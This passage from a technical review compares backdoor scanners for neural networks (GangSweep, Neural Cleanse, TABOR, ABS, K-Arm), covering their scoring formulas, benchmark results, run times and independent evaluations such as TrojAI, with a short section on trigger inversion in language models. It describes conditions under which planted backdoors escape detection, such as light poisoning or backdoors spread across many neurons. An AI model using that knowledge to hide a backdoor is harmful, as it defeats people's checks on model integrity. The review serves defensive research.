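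The L2 norm also penalises faint, widespread changes less than the L1 norm does. Changing 16 values by 1 and changing 1,600 values by 0.1 both give an L2 norm of 4, but the L1 norms are 16 and 160. GangSweep's search is therefore less biased against faint triggers that cover the whole picture.

### A generative adversarial network without a discriminator

Zhu and colleagues call their design a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A standard GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces imitations, such as fake photographs of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As both improve, the imitations come to resemble the real data.

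GangSweep replaces a GAN's discriminator with the suspect model, whose weights stay fixed. GangSweep also has no real triggers to compare with the generator's output. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) explains that a GAN needs samples of what it is meant to imitate, and a defender has no samples of the trigger.

GangSweep's design is closer to the one Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues used to attack ordinary classifiers in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They trained a generator against a fixed classifier and replaced the discriminator's loss with a "fooling loss". Adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss gave worse results.

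The difference matters because Zhu and colleagues say that the generator learns the unknown distribution of triggers around the target class and so exposes all of them. But neither of its losses rewards variety, and the size penalty favours a single trigger, as in Neural Cleanse.

Qiao and colleagues' method, MESA, feeds random noise to several generators and adds a term that pushes each to produce diverse triggers. They wanted diversity because a backdoored model responds to a continuous range of patterns, many of which work better than the attacker's own. In tests with 3-by-3-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, retraining with MESA's triggers lowered attack success rates from 92.3–99.8% to 1.2–5.9%, while retraining with a single reconstructed trigger left rates of 2.4–51.4%. However, MESA requires the defender to know the trigger's approximate size. Zhu and colleagues cite this work but did not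 compare GangSweep with it.

### Why perturbations should look alike for the target class

A planted trigger works regardless of what else the image shows, but the best perturbation for a clean class depends on the image. Zhu and colleagues add that the generator compresses each image into a few features before producing a perturbation. They believe this keeps the perturbations close to patterns the model learned in training, unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which consist of noise that does not resemble training data.

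The GangSweep paper illustrates this with a digit classifier in which a trigger in the bottom right corner makes the classifier output 8. For images of a 2 and a 6, the generator for class 8 produced almost the same perturbation, which resembled the trigger. The generator for class 0, which had no backdoor, produced very different perturbations for the two images.

In another illustration, Zhu and colleagues compared the generator with three standard methods for making adversarial examples, using a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a 3-by-3 white square. The three methods produced unrelated noise for two pictures of cars, while the generator produced similar patterns that looked like the square. But they limited the three methods to changes with an L2 norm of at most 0.1. Brightening the 27 colour values of a 3-by-3 square by half the full range gives a norm of about 2.6, so these methods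 could not have produced the trigger. The three methods also treat each image separately, unlike Neural Cleanse.

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, found better evidence for the underlying idea. They computed perturbations for individual images of clothing and added each one to the other images. This changed 8% of the predictions in two clean models and between 30% and 81% in eight models with backdoors. The effect also appeared with two triggers that a simple linear classifier could not reliably separate from clean data. They used ordinary gradient descent on the image, so finding perturbations that carry over from one image to another does not require a generator.

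*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared perturbations made for single images with one made for many images at once. The two types activated similar neurons only when they led to a backdoor's target class. A detector based on this similarity needed one clean image per class.

Clean models can also have patterns that work on many images. Poursaeed and colleagues found single patterns that made a classifier assign an average of 52.0% of ImageNet validation images to a chosen class, while changing no colour value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For "soccer ball", the share was 74.1%. Such natural triggers make it risky to treat similarity between images as proof of a backdoor.

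### What the error-surface pictures show

Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the solutions of both searches to explain why GangSweep finds several triggers where Neural Cleanse finds one. The plots show a wide, flat area with a loss close to zero for Neural Cleanse and a more clearly shaped valley for GangSweep, especially for a model with several triggers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse stops at an arbitrary point on the flat area, while GangSweep is more likely to reach the global minimum, the point with the lowest loss.

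They took the plotting method from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. It starts at a solution θ*, picks two random directions δ and η, and plots

f(a, b) = L(θ* + a·δ + b·η)

for a range of values of a and b. The result is a two-dimensional slice through a space that may have millions of dimensions. Li and colleagues warn that a surface can look like a simple bowl in such a slice without being one. They also show that plots of different networks can mislead unless the directions are scaled to match the size of each network's weights.

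The comparison in the GangSweep paper is even harder because Neural Cleanse adjusts the values of a mask and a pattern, while GangSweep adjusts a generator's weights. Their losses also differ. These differences could produce a flat area in one plot and a valley in the other.

The argument about stopping early also leaves out Neural Cleanse's penalty on large masks, which keeps its search going after the classification loss approaches zero. GangSweep's own L_adv becomes exactly zero once the attack succeeds. Even if GangSweep reached the global minimum, that minimum need not contain every trigger. The plots are compatible with an easier search, but they don't explain why GangSweep recovers several triggers.

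### Persistence, shift variance and shift distance

After training the generators, GangSweep tests whether their perturbations work on other images. It picks some images from each class, generates a perturbation for one of them and adds it to the others from the same class. The persistence is the share of these altered images that the model assigns to the class under test. If no class reaches 90%, the scan reports no backdoor. The paper does not explain how to combine the results from different source classes into one value.

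If at least one class passes, GangSweep examines the logits φ. The shift distance is

D = max φ(x′) − max φ(x)

Suppose the highest logit for an image of a stop sign is 12. If the perturbation raises the target class's logit to 30, the shift distance D is 18. A perturbation for a clean class may be just strong enough to change the answer, with a highest logit of 7, so D is −5. A large shift distance is suspicious because a planted trigger usually produces a much stronger response than it needs to change the answer.

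The shift variance is

V = var( φ(x′) − φ(x) )

and measures how much the change in the logits varies. The formula leaves open whether the program calculates the variance over images or over classes. Zhu and colleagues expect a low variance for a planted trigger because it should have much the same effect on every image, which suggests that they mean images.

In GangSweep's plots for road signs, the target class is separate from the others, with a low variance and a large distance. The plots also show why GangSweep has to compare classes within one model. Every class of the clean model had a variance above about 60, while every class of the backdoored model, including the clean classes, had a variance below about 50.

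GangSweep converts each measure into a score with the median and MAD, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes, but it keeps the sign. It then averages the score for variance, Z_V, and the score for distance, Z_D:

anomaly index = (Z_V + Z_D) / 2

GangSweep flags a class if the index is above 2. As printed, however, the formula lowers the index when the variance is suspiciously low, because Z_V is then negative. A class with Z_V = −3 and Z_D = 5 would have an index of 1 and not be flagged. Reversing the sign of Z_V would raise the index to 4. Neither the text nor the printed algorithm reverses the sign, so it is unclear how the program calculates the index.

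The paper compares the measures on three backdoored models. The table shows which classes each measure flagged, with the scores in brackets.

| Model | Triggers | Actual target | Persistence | Shift distance | Shift variance | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 7 (8.1) | None (1.37) | 1 (4.39) |
| Road signs | 2 | 37 | 37 | 37 (7.47) | 38 (2.09) | 37 (3.63) |
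| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4 (4.37) | None (1.48) | 4 (2.27) |

Each measure made mistakes when used alone. Persistence flagged three uninfected CIFAR-10 classes because the generator had found perturbations that caused at least 90% of other images to be classified as them. On ImageNet, shift distance flagged class 7 as well as the target. Shift variance never flagged the target, and on road signs it flagged the wrong class. Only the combined index flagged the target and nothing else in all three models.

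But the variance seems to have added almost nothing to the evidence that the target class was backdoored. If the combined index is an average, the target's variance score must be twice the index minus the distance score. This gives 0.68 for ImageNet, −0.21 for road signs and 0.17 for CIFAR-10, all close to zero. These are rough estimates, since the published figures may be averages over several runs and the ImageNet distance score may belong to class 7. They suggest that the question of the sign made little difference here, and that the program did not simply average absolute values, because the road-sign index would then be at least 3.74.

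When the variance score is near zero, the average is about half the distance score, so a class needs a distance score above 4 to be flagged. This stricter requirement may have removed class 7.

### Five benchmarks and three attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested GangSweep on one backdoored model and one clean model for each of five benchmarks. The last two columns show the attack success rate before and after they repaired the backdoored model.

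| Benchmark | Classes | Attack | Trigger, in pixels | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | BadNets | 4 × 4 | 99.8% | 0.24% |
| Road signs | 43 | BadNets | 4 × 4 | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | BadNets | 4 × 4 | 99.0% | 0.44% |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | Trojan Attack | 60 × 60 | 97.1% | 5.60% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 10 | Hidden Trigger | 30 × 30 | 76.8% | 9.60% |

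The Hidden Trigger attack poisons the training data with images that look normal, have correct labels and do not contain the trigger. In this test, the backdoor affected only images from one source class. GangSweep can in principle handle such a backdoor because it measures persistence separately for each source class.

GangSweep reports an anomaly index above 2 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean model. However, the figure with these results covers only four benchmarks. It omits VGG-Face, and the paper gives no anomaly index for VGG-Face elsewhere.

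It is also hard to see how the persistence test could have worked on VGG-Face. The test needs at least two images from the same class, one to generate the perturbation and another to try it on, but the validation set had 2,622 images for 2,622 people, an average of one each.

Four clean models are too few to learn much about false alarms, as were the five used for Neural Cleanse. Zhu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results, but they do not mention training new models each time. Scanning the same model repeatedly would show how stable the search is but would not add evidence about other models.

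### Large and transparent triggers

Neural Cleanse was the only other scanner in these experiments. To compare how GangSweep and Neural Cleanse respond to trigger size, Zhu and colleagues backdoored road-sign models using Firefox logos of four sizes as triggers. The largest logo covered a quarter of the 32-pixel-wide image.

| Size of the logo | GangSweep's index | Neural Cleanse's index |
|---|---|---|
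| 4 × 4 | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| 8 × 8 | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| 12 × 12 | 8.47 | 1.8 (missed) |
| 16 × 16 | 2.55 | 1.6 (missed) |

GangSweep found the right class every time. Its index does not fall steadily as the trigger gets larger, which suggests that the index varies considerably between models. At 16 by 16 pixels, the index was not far above the threshold. Wang and colleagues had detected larger white squares with Neural Cleanse, so Neural Cleanse's limit seems to depend on the kind of trigger as well as its size.

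In a second series, a Firefox logo covered the whole road sign at different levels of transparency. A higher number means a fainter logo.

| Transparency | GangSweep's index | Neural Cleanse's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 (also flagged a wrong class) |
| 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 (missed) |
| 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 (missed) |

Neural Cleanse detected the two strongest logos even though they filled the picture. A small part of a strong logo may have been enough to activate the backdoor, in which case Neural Cleanse would need only a small mask. With a faint logo, the model may have to rely on changes across the whole image, which require a large mask.

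GangSweep again found the right class in all four models, but its index for the faintest logo was 2.10, barely above the threshold of 2. Neither series included clean models, so there is no way to tell how often a clean class would also score slightly above 2.

### Several triggers at once

Zhu and colleagues compared four arrangements of a 4-by-4 white square in CIFAR-10 models: one square, a square in each bottom corner, a square in all four corners, and a square placed at random in one of the two bottom corners, which they call a dynamic trigger. The dynamic trigger is the hardest case for a search that returns one small mask, because a square in either corner activates the backdoor.

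GangSweep's perturbations showed both squares in the two-square model and in the model with random placement. Neural Cleanse recovered only the right-hand square in the two-square model. With random placement, it returned a single pattern elsewhere in the picture.

These examples are the best evidence that GangSweep can recover several triggers together, even though its losses do not require it to. However, the squares were all the same colour, and similar triggers may be easier for one generator to reproduce than triggers with nothing in common.

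Zhu and colleagues also used GangSweep's perturbations, along with clean validation images, to repair the networks by unlearning for three epochs, or passes through the data. The attack success rate fell below 1% in all four arrangements. Unlearning with Neural Cleanse's patterns worked much less well when there were several triggers. But Zhu and colleagues do not report repeating the cycle of scanning and unlearning that Wang and colleagues had used to remove nine triggers.

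Zhu and colleagues also tested repair against attacks that shrink images by 20% or flip them horizontally, which moves the trigger. After repair with GangSweep, the attacks succeeded 1.60% of the time with shrinking and 0.60% with flipping. After repair with Neural Cleanse, they succeeded 18.8% and 74.9% of the time.

### Accuracy after repair

Repair raised accuracy on clean images in all five main benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10, where the clean model scored 83.5%, and from 70.8% to 80.6% on VGG-Face. Removing a backdoor would not normally make a model more accurate than one that never had a backdoor, so the additional training itself probably improved these models.

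The VGG-Face and ImageNet results may have a simpler explanation. Zhu and colleagues retrained these models on the entire validation sets of 2,622 and 1,000 images, and the paper reports test sets of the same sizes. If the validation and test images were the same, the accuracy after repair partly measures how well the models remembered them.

The repair experiments also lack a control in which models are retrained on clean images alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such retraining removed most or all of the effect of the Trojan Attack backdoors. The improvement on VGG-Face, from 97.1% to 5.60%, may therefore have little to do with the perturbations GangSweep found.

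### Untested settings and missing rivals

GangSweep has several fixed settings: the persistence threshold of 90%, the index threshold of 2, the value of k and the two values of α. Zhu and colleagues did not report how changing them affects detection. Their method therefore only partly addresses their objection to TABOR's many weights, since it has fewer weights but more decision thresholds.

The GangSweep paper does not compare its method with TABOR or ABS, and later studies have not always done so. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) includes Neural Cleanse, ABS and TABOR among its seven rival methods, but not GangSweep. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports that GAN-based trigger recovery often performs worse when the trigger has many dimensions, which could matter for large images.

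Several of GangSweep's developers later tested it on backdoors without triggers (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021, *CLEAR*). These backdoors make a model misclassify one particular image, or a few images of one object, and no pattern added to other images would activate them. The researchers trained ten such models for each combination of attack and network architecture. GangSweep's perturbations for these models looked like those from clean models, and GangSweep, Neural Cleanse and ABS detected none of the backdoors. Trigger inversion in general has this limit, because it searches for a pattern that works across images.

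## How much computation a scan takes

A trigger search runs the suspect model on many images at every step, and most scanners repeat the search for every class. The cost of a scan is roughly

number of searches × steps per search × images per step × cost of one pass

In one pass, the program runs the model forwards on an image and then backwards to get the gradient. A pass takes more computation with deeper networks and larger images. The table shows which steps use the computation in each of the four methods, for a model with N classes.

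| Method | Searches by gradient descent | What makes a scan slow |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | N | Number of classes |
| TABOR | N | Number of classes, with about twice as many passes per step |
| ABS | 10 | Number of neurons to stimulate in large models |
| GangSweep | N generators to train | Number of classes |

### One search per class

Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 classes. Each class took an average of 14.6 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics processor (GPU), so a full scan took 14.6 × 1,283 ≈ 18,700 seconds, or 5.2 hours. The searches are independent, so spreading them over several GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

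A full scan could take up to 17 days for more complicated models, such as the face-recognition models from the Trojan Attack. These models have 2,622 classes, only about twice as many as YouTube Face, but 17 days works out to about 560 seconds per class, 38 times as long as for YouTube Face. Their images have 19 times as many pixels and their network has 16 layers instead of eight, so most of the increase probably comes from the extra computation in each pass.

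Searching every pair of classes for source-specific backdoors would take far longer. At 14.6 seconds each, the 1.6 million pairs in YouTube Face would take 278 days. The proposed divide-and-conquer search would take about 54 hours, if the logarithm in its extra factor of log N is base 2.

### Stopping weak searches early

A search roughly finds the trigger in its first few steps and spends most of the remaining steps refining it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran all the YouTube Face searches together for a few steps and ranked the classes by mask size after each step. After about ten steps, around 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks carried over from one step's list to the next. The program stopped once more than 50 classes had carried over ten times in a row.

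This stage took 35 minutes. The program then completed the search for the 100 leading classes and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. That took 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours, 75% less than the full scan. The anomaly index of the infected class was almost the same (3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full scan), and the number of wrongly flagged classes fell from 23 to nine. The running time still grows with the number of classes because every class goes through the first stage.

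Early stopping also risks discarding the target class. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 14-class model from the TrojAI competition whose target class still had a larger mask than most others after ten steps. A scan that kept only the five classes with the smallest masks discarded the target. Wang and colleagues had kept 100 classes, which left much more room for error.

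Even so, early stopping does not seem to be the main reason for Neural Cleanse's poor results on TrojAI models. In the first round of the competition, Shen and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for the full scan and 71% with early stopping. For the next three rounds, they report 57% for the full scan and between 51% and 58% with early stopping.

### More work in each step

TABOR also runs one search per class, but each step takes more passes. One penalty needs an extra pass for each image with the trigger area blanked out, and another needs a single pass for the trigger alone. A step with 32 images therefore takes 65 passes instead of 32. The penalties on size and scatter need no extra passes because they depend only on the mask and pattern.

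The computation needed to adjust TABOR's six weights is harder to estimate. Guo and colleagues used 500 epochs for each search. If every adjustment requires a complete new search, the total rises in proportion to the number of adjustments, but if the program changes the weights between epochs, the adjustments add little computation.

Guo and colleagues published no run times for TABOR, but Shen and colleagues timed it on the first-round TrojAI models. It took an average of 1,142 seconds per model, compared with 624 for Neural Cleanse. That is about 1.8 times as long, which is close to the increase expected from TABOR's extra passes, although the two programs may also have run for different numbers of steps.

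Each step of GangSweep passes through the generator as well as the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 913 seconds per model for GangSweep and 653 for Neural Cleanse, both on an RTX 2080 Max-Q laptop GPU. On VGG-Face, GangSweep was 8.3 times faster than Neural Cleanse. Zhu and colleagues explain that the generator needs fewer than 15 epochs because its output doesn't have to contain fine detail.

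The GangSweep paper gives no absolute times for VGG-Face and does not say whether Neural Cleanse used early stopping. If it did not, and early stopping would have cut its running time by 75%, as on YouTube Face, GangSweep's advantage would shrink to about a factor of two. Part of GangSweep's computation also grows with the square of the number of classes, because it tests each generator on images from every other class. Each test takes little computation because it needs no gradients, but VGG-Face has almost 6.9 million pairs of classes.

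### Stimulating neurons instead of searching classes

ABS avoids a separate search for each class by looking for suspicious neurons first. Calculating its stimulation functions exactly would require finding every turn point, where a curve bends. Let N now be the number of neurons in each layer, rather than the number of classes. The first layer after the stimulated neuron can create up to about N bends, which divide the curve into about N segments. Each neuron in the next layer can add a bend to every segment, making about N² in total. In the worst case, the work for k layers grows in proportion to N^k, written O(N^k). Three layers of 1,000 neurons could produce a billion bends.

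Real networks have far fewer, but Liu and colleagues still needed hours to scan a complex model exactly. Sampling takes less computation because the program only runs the later layers forwards for a limited number of activation values. Each run gives the outputs for all classes at once.

ABS then reconstructs a trigger for each candidate neuron. On VGG-Face, this took 300 seconds for ten candidates. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take more than eight hours. Limiting the candidates to ten keeps this stage short, but the scan then depends on how well ABS ranks the neurons. In one TrojAI model, Shen and colleagues found that the neuron responsible for the backdoor ranked 134th.

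The table shows average times in seconds, with one image per class for both methods.

| Data and network | ABS, stimulation | ABS, reconstruction | ABS, total | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 35 | 80 | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 120 | 180 | 300 | 820 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| Road signs, NiN | 144 | 90 | 234 | 15,800 |
| Road signs, VGG | 300 | 260 | 560 | 30,200 |
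| Road signs, ResNet110 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 4,320 | 600 | 4,920 | Timed out |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 | Timed out after 96 hours |

Liu and colleagues describe ABS as consistently much faster than Neural Cleanse, but on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110 it took only 7% less time. Its advantage was much larger on road signs, where Neural Cleanse took 37 to 48 times as long as it did with the same networks on CIFAR-10. The road-sign models have 4.3 times as many classes, and each step uses 4.3 times as many images because there is one image per class. Together, these differences account for a factor of about 18. The rest of the increase may come from searches that needed more steps.

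The time ABS takes still depends partly on the number of classes. The ImageNet and VGG-Face models have nearly the same architecture, but stimulation took about four times as long on VGG-Face. ABS used one image per class, so it had to stimulate the neurons on 2,622 images for VGG-Face, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues suggested saving time by first discarding uninteresting neurons. In *AGNES* (2023), Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues instead group neurons with similar activations on clean images and stimulate one neuron from each group. They expect the neurons that respond to a trigger to end up in the same group, because all of them should be fairly inactive on clean images. The scan could miss the backdoor if that group also contains harmless neurons.

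### K-Arm: moving effort between classes

Early stopping and the ABS ranking each make one selection and never return to the rejected candidates, whereas K-Arm, a method by Shen and colleagues, repeatedly revises its selection. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Each "arm" in K-Arm is a trigger search for one target class or for one ordered pair of classes. A model with N classes therefore has N + N(N − 1) = N² arms, or 1,849 for the road-sign model. The scan proceeds as follows:

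1. Every arm gets two turns. In each turn, the program tries to find a smaller mask that still works on at least 99% of the images, and gives up after ten epochs.
2. The program then picks one arm at a time. With a probability of 70% it takes the arm with the highest score, and otherwise it picks one at random.
3. It stops when it has found a sufficiently small mask or run out of time.

The score combines the speed at which a mask has been shrinking with its current size:

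score = (first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 100,000 / current mask size

The printed formula subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, which would penalise progress, but the accompanying explanation calls for the order shown here.

Suppose arm A's mask has shrunk from 5,000 to 2,000 in 30 seconds, and arm B's from 1,500 to 1,250 in 50 seconds. A scores 100 + 50 = 150 and B scores 5 + 80 = 85, so A gets the next turn although its mask is larger. If A's mask has only shrunk to 1,900 after 150 seconds, A's score falls to about 73 and B gets the next turn. The random choices also give other arms another chance.

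The target class's mask often shrinks slowly at first. In a sample of 400 backdoored TrojAI models, the target class had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of models after the first two turns, but in about 90% by the end of the search.

With many arms, the first two turns alone take a lot of computation. K-Arm can therefore discard unpromising arms beforehand by running the model on clean images. Shen and colleagues reason that poisoned training also links the target class to ordinary features of the stamped images, which raises the target's output even when the trigger is absent. For a backdoor that affects all classes, the program keeps a class only if its output ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of the images. This reduced the 1,000 ImageNet classes to about 20. If a backdoor does not raise the target's output this way, the filter may discard the target class.

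Another version searches each promising pair of classes in both directions, which roughly doubles the time. This helps distinguish a planted trigger, which should be small only towards the target class, from a natural trigger between two similar classes, which tends to be small in both directions.

Shen and colleagues timed all the methods below on one machine with a Quadro RTX 6000 GPU. The figures are average seconds per model, and a dash means they reported no time.

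| Scanner | TrojAI, round 1 | TrojAI, rounds 2–4 | ImageNet, backdoor for all classes | ImageNet, backdoor for one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 | Over 30,000 | 221,000 | Over 1 million |
| Neural Cleanse with early stopping | 508 | 3,210–3,708 | 43,000 | 171,000 |
| TABOR | 1,142 | Over 30,000 | – | – |
| ABS | 543 | 525–1,527 | 4,900 | 389,000 |
| K-Arm | 276 | 1,624–1,957 | 19,000 | 86,000 |
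| K-Arm with filter | – | 111–166 | 224 | 2,000 |
| K-Arm with filter, both directions | – | 204–341 | – | 4,000 |

Most of K-Arm's speed comes from its filter. Without it, K-Arm was slower than ABS in rounds 2 to 4 and on ImageNet models whose backdoor affected all classes. Shen and colleagues report that the version of K-Arm that searches in one direction was 4.8 to 10.8 times faster than its fastest rival in those three rounds. The more accurate two-way version was 2.6 to 4.9 times faster.

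### Why times from different papers do not compare

The developers of the four methods used different GPUs, networks and numbers of images, and even the same scanner's time on the same data can vary widely. Zhu and colleagues measured 653 seconds for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, while Liu and colleagues measured between 330 and 1,370 seconds, depending on the network. Comparing times across papers is therefore a poor way to tell which method is faster. Shen and colleagues' measurements are more useful because they used one machine and the same batch size for the methods based on trigger searches, though they were testing their own method against its rivals.

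### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) compares how long several methods take per sample, rather than how long they take to scan a model. For road signs, it reports 74.84 seconds for Neural Cleanse, 12.04 for a method labelled "GS", probably GangSweep, and 430.24 for MESA, which trains several generators. The paper's own preliminary check took 0.27 seconds because it does not go through every class. Its more thorough analysis took 22.12 seconds, so the scheme uses it only on samples that the first check flags as suspicious.

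Object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture, are much harder to scan than classifiers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per detector, 300 times the ten-minute limit. ODSCAN, a newer method, finished in a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean images to select the most likely pairs of source and target classes, then searches for triggers only for those pairs.

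Scanners that do not reconstruct a trigger can be faster still. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), one version of a scanner called DFBScanner took 1.13 milliseconds per model on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the average was 4.84 milliseconds. The comparison with other scanners excludes model loading time, which could easily exceed a millisecond. Users also get no reconstructed trigger to inspect or to use in making the model unlearn the backdoor.

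Trigger inversion still takes a lot of computation for language models, where the search has to choose among separate tokens (words or parts of words) rather than smoothly adjust pixels. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that different methods took from 8 to 1,400 minutes on a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, using one Nvidia A100 GPU. The paper's own token search is much slower than its variant that only detects backdoors, and for longer triggers the computation the token search needs grows roughly with the square of the maximum trigger length.

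## How the methods did in independent tests

Most of the results so far come from a method's own developers or from researchers promoting a rival method. Other people have tested the methods less often, and neither of the two main studies included GangSweep. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and ABS. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, tested ABS and TABOR alongside their own scanner, FeatureRE, although one of them had also worked on ABS.

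### A target class that stands out

Qiu and colleagues tested both scanners under conditions that should suit them. They trained CIFAR-10 and road-sign models with a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image as the trigger. The trigger made the models classify images of every class as one target class. The researchers then scanned the models with the code released by the scanners' developers.

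In an independent test of Neural Cleanse, the testers chose four networks with 33 to 43 million weights but very different depths. They scanned one backdoored and one clean model for each combination of network and dataset. The triggers worked more than 99% of the time.

| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | Both models judged correctly | Both models flagged |
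| ResNet101 | 101 | Neither flagged | Both flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | Neither flagged | Neither flagged |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | Neither flagged | Neither flagged |

Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones. In the deeper networks, the pattern it reconstructed for the target class looked more like ordinary images of that class than like the planted trigger. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the search harder. Depth cannot explain everything, because the shallowest network also produced a false alarm on road signs. The test included only one model of each kind, so another training run might have changed some of the verdicts.

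How well ABS worked depended on how much of the training data the researchers had poisoned. They trained two kinds of network on both datasets and poisoned 1.5%, 11% or 50% of the images. At 1.5% and 11%, the success rate of the reconstructed trigger (REASR) stayed below the 88% cutoff in the released code, although the real triggers worked almost every time. The scores were close to those of clean models, so a different cutoff would not have helped. Qiu and colleagues think heavy poisoning concentrates a backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many. When they deliberately spread a backdoor over many neurons, ABS missed it even with 50% poisoning. On one CIFAR-10 network, the highest REASR was 56% for the backdoored model and 58% for the clean one.

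This conflicts with the ABS paper, whose models with 1% and 9% poisoning all scored at least 90%. Qiu and colleagues could match those scores only if the scores represented the best case. But in tests on patch triggers by Wang, Mei and colleagues, ABS found 18 of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and flagged none of 20 clean ones. The two studies may have used different poisoning rates, so ABS's single-neuron assumption probably holds for some ordinary backdoors but not others.

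*CSO-LLM* gives a more general reason why outlier tests fail. A target class is easy to reach partly because of the planted trigger and partly because of the ordinary features of that class. Other classes have only their ordinary features, but these can be strong enough to set off a false alarm or hide the real target. Light poisoning makes the trigger's contribution smaller.

A fix published in 2026, called class subspace orthogonalization, penalises a candidate trigger during the search if its effect inside the network resembles the features of ordinary images from the class under test. This should remove most of what the search could exploit in an uninfected class, while leaving the planted trigger's contribution in the target class. According to *CSO-LLM*, written by the group that developed the fix, adding this penalty to Neural Cleanse and two other detectors substantially improved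 detection and reduced false alarms. EX-RAY, the check for natural triggers that ABS's developers added, makes a similar comparison, but only after the search.

### Hidden models in the TrojAI competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to test backdoor detectors. Teams submitted their detectors to a server, which ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of three teams that used trigger inversion.

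The table shows the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A dash means the report lists no trigger-inversion result for that team.

| Image classification round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
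| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The Purdue team included developers of ABS, who had changed the method considerably for the competition. The teams could also tune their detectors on labelled example models, which ordinary users do not have. The scores therefore show what specialists could achieve with trigger inversion, but are weak evidence of how well the four published programs work. In the K-Arm paper's tests on TrojAI models, the original Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing after the first round.

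A high AUC also doesn't establish what threshold to use when judging a single model. Qiu and colleagues tested MNTD, a detector that learns from thousands of example models. It had a good AUC, but with a threshold taken from its training models, it judged only 50% to 53% of the test models correctly.

Of the 410 clean models in the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, 26 (about 6%) were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Those in the February 2021 round had often undergone stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed images, but Reese and colleagues caution that they have not established a causal link.

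Detectors were less accurate on models with few classes. In the September 2022 round, 96 detectors from six teams averaged 76% accuracy on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. Outlier tests work poorly with few classes, but they may not be the cause of this gap, because some of the detectors analyse a model's weights without searching for a trigger.

### Triggers that are not fixed patches

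Neural Cleanse and TABOR look for one pattern in one place. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested scanners on triggers that change the whole image. They trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each of four attacks, and gave every scanner ten clean images per class. For ABS and FeatureRE, the table shows how many of the 20 backdoored models each found, followed by the number of false alarms on the 20 clean ones. For TABOR, the table shows the share of all 40 models that TABOR classified correctly.

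| Trigger | ABS | TABOR | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 18, with 0 false alarms | About 90% | 20, with 1 false alarm |
| Photo filter | 13, with 0 | 53% | 18, with 1 |
| Slight warping of the image | 11, with 0 | 50% | 18, with 1 |
| A different pattern for each image | 3, with 0 | 50% | 19, with 1 |

TABOR's figure for patches is estimated from the averages in the paper. TABOR had almost no success with the other triggers, where its accuracy was close to the 50% that a scanner would get by never flagging anything. On road signs, with ten backdoored and ten clean models, it found two of the warping backdoors and raised two false alarms, while ABS found five and raised none. ABS's search for filters also did worse than in its developers' own tests.

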